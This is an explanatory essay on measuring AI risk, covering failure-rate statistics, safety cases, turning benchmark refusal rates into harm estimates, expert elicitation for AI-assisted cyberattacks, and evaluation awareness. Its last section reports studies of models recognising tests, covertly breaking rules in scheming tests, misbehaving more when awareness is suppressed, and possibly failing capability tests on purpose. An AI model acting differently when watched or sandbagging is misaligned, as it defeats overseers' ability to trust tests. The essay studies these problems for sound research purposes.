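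For the gravest failures, a rate of one in a million conversations is far too high. If the 700 million people who use leading AI systems each week had only one conversation a week each, they would have about 36 billion a year. A one-in-a-million failure rate would mean 36,000 failures a year. To show that the expected number of failures was below one a year, testers would need about 110 billion conversations without a failure.

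### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief in the light of evidence, to ask what someone should expect after a test without failures. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for a further time t without failing, after a time t₀ without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a one-half chance of running another 1,000 without one. If we treat prompts like hours, a model that has passed 1,000 prompts has only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through the next million without a failure.

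An observer who already had good reason to expect a reliable system would get better odds, but most of the confidence would come from that prior reason. In one of their examples, engineers who want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before they start.

A developer might cite its record as the reason to believe its next model is safe. Suppose its last ten models all proved safe. If every model has the same unknown chance of being safe, and the observer knows nothing else, the expected chance for the next one is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of failure is much too high if a failure could kill thousands of people. The calculation also assumes that the new model is like the old ones, but developers release new models largely because those models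 can do more.

### From a top claim to evidence

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. Someone writing a safety case starts with a top claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and keeps dividing until evidence can support each one.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model will not enable someone without laboratory training to make a dangerous virus. Its safety case might look like this:

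| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A novice can't succeed without help in diagnosing failed experiments | Interviews with virologists | The novice has a trained friend |
| The model can't solve test problems of this kind | No successes on 60 problems | It succeeds occasionally |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Repeated attempts, with tools and extra training | Someone finds a better way to prompt it |
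| The problems are no harder than the real work | Virologists compare the two | Real work provides clues that the test leaves out |
| Nothing will supply the ability after release | A review of tools the model could use | A later tool or model fills the gap |

The second row contains the benchmark score. Inferring from a model's failure on these tasks that it cannot do this in the real world depends on the claims in the three rows below, which no number of extra test problems can establish. For example, if the problems are harder than the real work, a model could fail all 60 and still give a novice useful help.

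Even the second row is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that solves none of 60 problems could still have a success rate of about 5%, which is different from having no ability. A novice who made 50 independent attempts at that rate would have a 92% chance of getting at least one correct answer. The novice would also have to recognise the correct answer, which might take weeks in a laboratory, so the practical danger is smaller than 92% suggests.

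Better evidence can strengthen a particular row. The trial with 153 novices measured laboratory work itself, so it bears more directly on the top claim than another 60 written problems would. But it was too small to rule out a large effect, and it tested models from 2025. A developer citing it for a stronger model would need a reason to think the result still held.

If such an argument succeeds, it can cover more use than any random sample. A failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures in a billion conversations. But if a developer is justifiably 99% sure that the model lacks the ability a failure requires, the chance of any such failure is at most 1%, however many conversations take place. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar distinction for software, between evidence that engineers have removed or avoided every fault, which supports a probability that the program is perfect,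 and evidence that the program fails less often than some stated rate. They name systems that stay in use for a long time as one case in which the first kind of evidence would help.

Inability is hard to show, however, and can't be claimed for every harm. A chatbot can clearly state a wrong dose, so a safety case for the pharmacy help line would have to show that wrong doses are rare enough and that customers or staff would catch most of them. That case would depend heavily on measured rates.

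### From many scores to one word

Developers already summarise large collections of test results as a judgement in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

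No formula determines whether the scores meet the standard of "sufficiently". People decide what the tests mean and how much risk is acceptable. Using judgment is reasonable here, since a test of writing malicious code and a test of breaking into a network have no natural common scale. But two models can receive the same rating on very different evidence, and the rating doesn't show how close either came to the next threshold.

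OpenAI made such a judgement under uncertainty with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it wrote that it had determined that Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability", and it required its strictest security for work involving them. It acted before it had established that the model had crossed the threshold. Acting before there is proof of danger is sensible when the risk is grave, because waiting for proof would favour release whenever the tests were inconclusive.

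OpenAI also asked for evidence before continuing to train. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", where alignment means that a model does what its developers intend. Like a safety case, the decision put the burden of proof on the developer, but at an earlier stage. OpenAI still had to judge whether the behaviour of smaller models was good evidence about a larger run.

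Developers can also change their safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own. If a developer redefines its thresholds, readers can compare ratings from before and after the change only if the developer publishes the evidence for each.

### How much confidence an argument deserves

The main objection to safety cases is that nobody has measured how often they are right. Suppose experts are 95% sure of each of the five claims about the virus, though that figure is itself an opinion. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If at most one claim can be false, it is 75%. So even if every row is convincing, the whole case has roughly a one-in-four chance of containing a false claim. The top claim could still be true if one of the five were false,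 but the case would no longer establish it.

Adding more kinds of evidence helps only to a limited extent. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product with both a good development process and a long test without failures. They concluded that an observer should be more confident than with either alone, but not dramatically so. A safety case, like a small test, can provide too little support for a safety claim if each of its parts provides only modest support.

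Critics can also point to software standards. Aviation authorities could not verify extremely low rates of software failure, so they certified software largely on whether its makers had followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators required a very low failure rate but accepted evidence that could not establish it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a partly different approach in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that users of the standard still disagreed about what following its practices showed about a system's dependability.

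AI developers are in a weaker position than aircraft engineers to make such an argument. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models, and write that emerging safety practices may undermine established ones. An aircraft engineer can appeal to decades of experience with similar designs, while an AI developer may have only a few months of experience with a model's predecessor. The developer also has a commercial interest in finding its own argument persuasive.

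Defenders reply that a test score depends on the same assumptions without stating them. A developer that releases a model because the model failed all 60 virology problems is relying on every row of the table, even if no one has written it down. Publishing the rows gives outsiders more to object to than a score of "0 of 60" does. For example, an outside virologist can object that the problems left out photographs that a novice would have, and the developer can run the test again with photographs.

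Littlewood and Strigini go further and argue that engineers should express their confidence in a claim as a probability. They acknowledge that some respected practitioners reject such numbers for design faults because they see them as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. They answer that the uncertainty exists with or without the numbers. They consider it "a benefit, not a defect" if the calculation shows that engineers have little ground for confidence in a system before its release.

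The reply is a convincing criticism of bare scores, but a clearly stated assumption can still be false. A safety case is therefore most useful when outsiders can challenge it and the company is prepared to delay a release if they succeed. A private document that leadership reads after choosing a release date would have little of this value.

Developers could also start measuring how reliable their arguments are. Littlewood and Strigini regret that software engineers don't record how often a property that someone has "proved" turns out to be false. An AI developer could keep such a record for the smaller claims in its safety cases. It can check within months whether someone has found a better way to prompt the model or a new tool has supplied the missing ability, whereas it can't wait for a catastrophe to test the main claim. If 6 of a developer's last 40 such smaller claims had proved false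 within a year, readers would have reason to doubt its next claim of 95% confidence. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, similarly recommend that safety cases for systems that remember earlier interactions include measurements taken over time in realistic work.

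## Whether a benchmark failure rate can be turned into a rate of harm

The pharmacy chain can get a benchmark result for its model, but it needs to know how many customers its help line will injure. In principle, it can estimate the missing figures (how many customers ask about doses, how many act on a bad answer and how badly it hurts them) and multiply them together. Engineers assess nuclear plants in much the same way. Researchers disagree about whether the estimates available for AI are good enough to give a meaningful result.

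### Weighting failures by how often people ask

The easiest step to add is prevalence. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries in the same category:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and prevalence comes from WildChat. The table gives the results for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

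| Category | Prompts refused | Share of real queries | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for the last two categories. The figures here follow its appendix, where the results match the formula.

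The model would fail about a thousand times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, a difference that is easy to miss from the refusal rates alone, which are above 80% in all four categories. Most of the difference comes from prevalence. The rest comes from the refusal rates, since the model refuses 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 80.6% of sexual content prompts, which means it fails on 2.2% and 19.4%, a ninefold difference.

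Weighting can also change which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models, but it does so only within a single category. Averaged over the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of prompts and the smallest Llama 3 model refused 83%. After weighting, Opus has about 20,000 expected failures per million queries and Llama about 13,700, because Opus refused fewer of the sexual prompts, which are by far the most common type of request. This doesn't establish that Opus is more dangerous, since the formula counts an explicit story the same as instructions for self-harm.

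The formula is also valid only if test prompts and real queries in a category are the same kind of request. A benchmark that scores refusals must use prompts that a model should refuse. But many real messages about self-harm come from people in distress, who need a good answer, and refusing them may do more harm than answering.

Weighting the results of a small test does not remove the uncertainty caused by its size. Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm prompt, so its expected frequency is zero. The published refusal rates for self-harm are all multiples of 1 in 90, which suggests that the test had about 90 such prompts. Ninety refusals out of 90 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.3%, which is higher than Haiku's 2.2%.

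Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample. They claim only that even rough prevalence figures can change how people interpret a benchmark, and their results support this.

### A calculation that ends in dollars

To get from frequency to harm, Yu and colleagues estimate the annual copyright liability of a company whose chatbot has 1,000 users a day.

| Step | Estimate | Where the figure comes from |
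|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | Ten queries per user per day |
| Share that are jailbreaks seeking copyrighted text | 1% | All jailbreaks in WildChat |
| Failure rate on those queries | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench, a test of jailbreaks |
| Share of failures that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| Cost of a lawsuit | $31,591 | US court awards from 2011 to 2020 |

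Multiplying the first three rows gives 219 failures a year. If 0.2% of those lead to lawsuits, there would be 0.44 lawsuits a year, or about one every two years, at an average cost of about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round this cost to $10,000 and present it as an illustration of the method.

Most of these figures measure something slightly different from what the calculation needs. The 1% covers jailbreaks of every kind. If only 1 in 50 of them sought copyrighted text, the liability would fall below $300. But the calculation also leaves out people who ask for a paywalled article without using a jailbreak.

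The lawsuit rate of about 0.2% comes from dividing 3,944 federal cases a year by about 2 million takedown notices. But a copyright owner sends a notice only after finding a copy, and a chatbot's answer usually appears on one person's screen, where the owner is unlikely to see it. The share of failures that end in court is therefore probably far below 0.2%.

The cost figure relies on an average that understates the mean award, because Yu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the awards and converted the result back into dollars. If nine awards are $10,000 and one is $1 million, this method gives about $16,000, but the mean is $109,000. An expected annual cost has to use the mean because the company must also pay the rare huge awards. In the published data, awards two standard deviations below and above the middle are $345 and $2.9 million. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution,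 the mean is about $400,000, which raises the annual liability to about $180,000.

The same problem would arise with injuries. If most customers who take a wrong dose feel sick for an evening but a few die, a calculation based on the typical case will leave out most of the harm.

### The same failure rate and 14 times the burden

Yu and colleagues also estimate the effects of their demonstration benchmark, which tests how chatbots reply to American teenagers in distress. They first estimate how many relevant conversations each product has:

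conversations per month = N × f × π × q

N is the number of teenagers who have used generative AI for mental-health advice (5.4 million), f is the assumed number of conversations each has per month, π is the share of teenagers a product reaches, and q is the prevalence of the problem. Yu and colleagues multiply the result by the severity of the test scenarios and by how far the model's answers fall short of good practice to get what they call the potential-harm burden. The table gives their results for suicide attempts that cause injury.

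| Model | Platform share | Inadequate answers | Monthly interactions | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers equally often, but GPT's total burden is about 14 times as large because ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many teenagers. Per interaction, GPT's burden is about a third lower than Claude's. A regulator deciding which company to talk to first would want the total burden, while a parent choosing a chatbot for one child would want the burden per interaction.

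The Gemini row doesn't fit the others. At the ratio in the other two rows, a 10% share would give 6,000 to 8,000 interactions, depending on whether the interactions column counts every conversation or only those with inadequate answers. The printed 14,000 would require a share of about 18% to 23%. If the share is a misprint, the burden may still be right. If the number of interactions is wrong and the burden depends on it, Gemini's burden should be about three or four times Claude's, rather than the seven times Yu and colleagues report.

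Two of the inputs are also proxies. The share of teenagers who use a chatbot for any purpose stands in for its share of mental-health conversations, and the prevalence of suicide attempts comes from a survey of high-school students. But a teenager who has attempted suicide may discuss it with a chatbot every night or never mention it. Yu and colleagues caution that the burden does not estimate how many teenagers come to harm.

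### Asking specialists for the missing number

For some steps, no data even roughly fits. For example, nobody has counted how often criminals succeed with help from a model of a given skill level. Researchers can instead use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to assess the risks of power plants.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to turn benchmark results into estimates of risk, using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise, so researchers can rank the exercises by difficulty.

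In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, and steals data or money. The specialists estimated the chance of success at only one of the six steps, creating and deploying the malware. They considered five exercises in turn, assuming each time that the exercise was the hardest the criminals' model could solve. The easiest took the fastest team 7 minutes and the hardest took 5.5 hours. The specialists wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups, and then revised it.

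Forecasters in a separate study had estimated a 25% chance of success without a model, which was the starting point. The specialists put the chance at 30% to 35% with models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

Only seven of the 20 people invited to the panel answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them who had misunderstood what they were estimating. On the hardest exercise, three of the remaining five gave final estimates of 70% to 75%, and the other two gave 38%. None of the five gave an estimate close to the average of 58%.

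The panel's opinions split by discussion group. One group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard exercises would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware involves many connected problems, unlike an isolated exercise, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Members of each group influenced one another, so the panel gave closer to two independent opinions than five.

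The specialists also had only 15 minutes for each exercise. Some said they felt inclined to raise their estimates each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues conclude that building more hacking exercises won't help, because the specialists disagreed about what success on an exercise means for a real attack. They recommend tests closer to the real task, such as trials that compare people working with and without a model.

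### From one step to nine kinds of attack

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, the organisation behind the pilot, published a fuller version of the method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate expected damage as a product:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has several stages, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances of success at each stage, assuming the previous stage succeeded. The researchers first use historical data and case studies to set a value for every factor for attackers without AI, and a specialist reviews these values. A panel of specialists then estimates most of the factors for attackers whose AI model can solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty.

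For each factor, each specialist gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value for every factor from these ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times to produce a spread of possible damages. Each draw takes all its values from the same specialist. If one person expects AI to help attackers at every stage, those high estimates stay together, which widens the spread.

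Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached agreed to take part. These specialists worked only on ransomware attacks on smaller companies, which still required about 50 sets of estimates from each person. To cover all nine kinds of attack, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five imaginary specialists.

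Estimated damage was higher with AI at the level of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, but the size of the increase depended heavily on who made the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human specialists' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the two panels' figures for the total increase could differ by more than a factor of ten.

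Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios. The simulated specialists argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the researchers had used for attacks without AI. Leaving out the rare, very costly attacks at the top of a range lowers the average even if the attacks haven't changed, so the fall may be partly due to the choice of ranges.

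Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates are also becoming outdated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model, as an example of AI that can increasingly carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

In one small, encouraging check of the method, the researchers sent a cybersecurity specialist 12 estimated probabilities for attacks without AI, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. However, he was judging familiar kinds of attack, and nobody has comparable experience of attacks that use a model more capable than any yet available.

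Researchers can recruit far larger panels if they ask broader questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Even assuming that society takes pragmatic precautions, they gave five of the risks each a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. With so many people, the result depends less on who took part. But the study reports ratings of whole risks, and doesn't estimate how a higher benchmark score would change those ratings. The experts may also share mistakes if most of them have read the same few reports.

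### How errors combine

Suppose a calculation has five factors, and each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the uncertainty in the result is

3^√5 ≈ 12

If the five errors are perfectly correlated, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If they are partly correlated, with a correlation of r between each pair on a logarithmic scale, it is a factor of 3^√(5 + 20r), which is about 38 when r is 0.3.

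Suppose the pharmacy chain estimates 50 injuries a year. If the errors in that estimate are independent, the true number could plausibly be from about 4 to 600. If the errors are all in the same direction, it could be less than 1 or more than 12,000.

Errors are likely to be in the same direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst a system could do. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, every factor that specialists estimate from the test score will probably be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this to be a "massive common cause of underestimation" across all their scenarios.

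Errors can also make the estimate too high. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on risk and adding a safety margin, as bridge engineers do. This makes sense for the worst case. But when a benchmark consists of hostile prompts, its failure rate is probably far above the rate in ordinary use, and a safety margin would make the estimate of everyday harm less accurate.

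Measuring a factor directly is the surest way to narrow the range. The pharmacy chain can count its conversations and check a sample to see how many are about doses. With two of the five factors known, the uncertainty falls from 12-fold to about 7-fold if the remaining errors are independent, and from 243-fold to 27-fold if they all push the estimate in the same direction.

How much a measurement narrows the estimate of harm depends on which factor the chain measures. Suppose the share of customers who act on a bad answer is uncertain 30-fold, and the other four factors only 1.5-fold each. If the errors are independent, the estimate is uncertain about 33-fold. A benchmark large enough to give the chain the model's exact failure rate would reduce that only to about 32-fold.

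Even a very uncertain estimate can be enough for a decision. If the chain will accept one serious injury a year and estimates one every thousand years, the true rate could be 243 times higher and still be below the limit, at about one every four years. If it estimates one every two years, a true rate three times higher would exceed the limit.

### When one link changes another

Ranges like these allow for mistakes in each factor, but multiplying averages can give the wrong answer even if every average is correct. Suppose the help line gets 100,000 questions about doses. Half come from experienced carers, who give all the relevant details. The model gives dangerous answers to 1 in 1,000 of their questions, and they act on 10% of those answers. The other half come from anxious new parents, who leave details out. The model gives dangerous answers to 19 in 1,000 of their questions, and they act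 on 50% of those answers.

On average, the model fails 1% of the time and 30% of customers would act on a bad answer. Multiplying these rates by the number of customers gives an estimate of 300 people taking a wrong dose. The true number is 480, because parents get most of the dangerous answers and are also the most likely to follow them. Instead of 30%, the calculation should have used 48%, the share of people who act on a dangerous answer among those who receive one.

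Yu and colleagues correctly make each probability in their copyright formula depend on the steps before it. But they use general figures for these probabilities, such as the lawsuit rate for all takedown notices, because nobody has collected figures for chatbot failures.

People also change their behaviour when a system changes. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year and succeed 25% of the time, for 250 successful attacks. If AI raises their success rate to 35%, they make 350 successful attacks. But if the higher success rate also attracts 50 more groups, the total rises to 525. SaferAI's specialists estimate the number of attackers and the chance of success for the same AI, so they can allow for some of this. But the simulation doesn't add attackers in the draws where success is more likely, though Murray and colleagues accept that more people might then try. Defenders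 may also adapt, and companies that start using AI to find their own weaknesses could push the success rate back down.

Ordinary users adapt in similar ways. Someone whose request is refused may reword it, so stricter refusals would lower the failure rate per prompt but could raise the number of prompts. This adaptation can also change prevalence figures. WildChat's users had some idea of what the 2023 and 2024 models they used would refuse, so a more permissive model might attract more harmful requests than WildChat suggests.

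Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety, doubts that calculations of this type suit AI, because failures arise from interactions between people and technology rather than from parts that break at random. Yu and colleagues reply that this is true of every complex system, including nuclear plants and aircraft, and that engineers in those fields use the numbers to aid their judgement. That is a fair answer about complexity, but nuclear engineers have decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail, and AI developers have few comparable records for the steps after a model gives its answer.

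### Publishing forecasts and scoring them

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by publishing forecasts of harm and then checking them. OpenAI has done this for the rate of bad responses, but not for the resulting harm.

Murray and colleagues propose two ways to test estimates of harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Researchers could register predictions before a trial that compares people working with and without AI. They could also compare their estimates with security companies' records. For example, in one scenario, SaferAI predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a hacking benchmark, the number of ransomware attacks per group in which criminals both lock and steal a victim's data will rise substantially. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. If they saw no change, SaferAI would have reason to revise its estimates. If they saw a rise, its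 cause would be less clear, because AI, criminals and defences all change at the same time.

Scoring requires many forecasts. If a team publishes 20, each with a range that it is 80% sure contains the true number, about 16 of the ranges should contain it. If only eight do, the team was overconfident, since a result that bad would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times if the outcomes were independent. A team could cheat by making its ranges enormous, so the forecasts should also have to beat a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be like this year. OpenAI's forecasts of bad responses did not clearly beat such a rule.

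Forecasting each step separately would help. If the pharmacy chain predicts 50 injuries and finds 5, it can't tell from the total what it got wrong. If it also predicted how many customers would ask about doses, how many would get a dangerous answer and how many would act on it, it could find which step it got wrong and correct it in its next forecast.

Forecasters can be tested on the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, even though nobody can score a forecast of one that hasn't happened. Before the trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, for instance, specialists could have used the models' benchmark scores to predict how many people would complete the work with and without a model. Anyone who expected a large improvement would have learned that they were probably reading too much into the scores.

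## Whether a model behaves in a test as it does in use

Any estimate of harm that starts from a test score assumes that the released system is the one that was tested, and that it behaves the same way with customers as it did in the test. The pharmacy chain's model may answer more carefully when a question looks like a test question, or its supplier may replace the model in March. Either would make the failure rate in the chain's calculation wrong, even if its other estimates are accurate.

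### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

To measure recognition, the team gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. To measure stated awareness, a monitoring model searched GPT-5.2's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. Another monitor looked for what the team calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work.

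| Source of the record | Recognised as a test | States that it is in a test | Reasons about grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

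The detector recognized 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests in each of the study's six groups. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file named solution.py. Its false alarms in real use came largely from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with school assignments. Replays keep the real user's words, which explains why the detector flagged them about as often as real conversations.

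The three measures can give very different results for the same test. In the tests for cheating, GPT-5.2 often reasoned about grading but rarely stated that it was in a test. The zeros for coding and mathematics are unsurprising, because the monitor counted only statements about tests of alignment.

The 26.8% figure also depends heavily on one of the 15 tests it pools. That test, Sabotage Safety Eval, supplied about 60% of the samples, and 43.7% of its samples included a statement from GPT-5.2 that it was being tested. The rate across the other 14 tests was about 1.8%, and in eight of them it was zero. Still, 1.8% is about 100 times the rate in real conversations.

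### Why recognition doesn't prove a change in behaviour

The detector had an easier task than the model being tested, because it read the finished record and was asked whether that record came from a test. A model working on a mathematics problem may never check whether it is being tested, or may check and still give the same answer.

If a model does behave differently in tests and in use, the difference may not be strategic. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes incidental from strategic dependence on signs of a test. A model with incidental dependence might answer neat exam questions well because its training included thousands of them, but do worse with a worried parent's misspelt message. A model with strategic dependence uses the signs of a test to pursue different objectives in tests and in use. More realistic prompts should fix incidental dependence,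 but they fix strategic dependence only if the model can no longer tell a test from real use.

How much awareness distorts a test depends on how much behaviour changes. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 0.1% of questions when it takes the conversation for a test, and to 1% otherwise. A conventional test, which it almost always recognises, would show a failure rate of 0.1%. In use, if it took 5.4% of real conversations for tests, the rate would be

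0.054 × 0.1% + 0.946 × 1% ≈ 0.95%

The conventional test would understate the failure rate more than ninefold, while a replay would get it about right. If the model failed 1% of the time in both cases, the conventional test would be accurate even with perfect recognition. A recognition rate of 99% is therefore a reason to look for a change in behaviour, but it does not measure how large that change is.

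### Evidence that tests understate the risk

The scheming tests in the table come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The study reports that extra training cut the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3. But the models' reasoning often mentioned being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. They therefore could not rule out that the awareness produced part of the improvement.

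Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in 2025. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* puts the model's rate of stated awareness in behavioural audits at 10% to 15%, up from 1% to 3% in earlier models. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment from the model's system card. Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity that had become stronger during alignment training, some of which were associated with fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model said less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more often.

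Developers have already lost some evidence because a model showed awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model had so often stated that it was in a test.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, have reported that stated awareness of being tested inflates the measured safety of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Bharadwaj, who summarises their work, adds that newer models say more often that they are being tested.

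Williams and colleagues also had a monitor rate how much GPT-5.2's reasoning about grading affected its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real use, mostly because such reasoning was much more common in the tests. If the monitor gave zero to every case without it, the average for the other cases was about 82 in the scheming tests and 67 in real use. These ratings are a model's judgement, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the reasoning and observes what happens.

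Awareness of being tested could also distort tests of dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that these abilities could go undetected before release as models get better at telling tests from use. In the safety case about a virus, for example, if the model deliberately failed the 60 virology problems, that would undermine the claim that it lacks the ability.

### Evidence that the effect is small or mixed

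Suppressing internal activity, as Anthropic did, may change more than a model's awareness of being tested. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this in open-weight models. They compared the activity of neurons, the small computing units inside a model, in sentences that mentioned a test and in the other sentences of the same reasoning. They then fixed the 5,000 neurons that differed most at their average activity in the other sentences. Stated awareness fell to 1.4% or less, from between 12.6% and 51.8% depending on the model and benchmark. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

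Refusals of harmful requests also fell. For the model QwQ-32B, Feng and colleagues estimate that the statements about being in a test explain only 4% to 10% of the fall. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned, while stated awareness stayed low.

The finding by Feng and colleagues weakens the simplest reading of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. Suppressing a pattern linked to suspicion might make a model behave worse because the same pattern helps it refuse, whether or not it believes it is being tested. But they studied refusals in a much smaller model, so their percentages may not apply to Sonnet 4.5.

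Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B, another open-weight model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. A benchmark of harmful requests could therefore overstate the failure rate if its prompts look like tests of instruction-following. The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the compliance, since some requests may make both more likely.

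A small effect from stated awareness is less reassuring if models can recognise a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues looked for an internal signal of evaluation in six open-weight models. At each model's best layer, the signal ranked a random benchmark prompt as more test-like than a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to benchmark prompts showed no stated awareness, and the signal barely predicted which responses did. The signal may partly reflect ordinary differences between benchmark questions and chat, so it doesn't prove that the models believed they were being tested.

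Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show more clearly that a model can still behave differently in tests after statements about the test are removed from its reasoning. They used models that researchers had trained to add type hints, a harmless kind of label in computer code, more often in tests than in use. They replaced parts of the reasoning until no statement about a test remained. One model still added type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because researchers trained the models to do this, the result does not show how often ordinary models behave this way.

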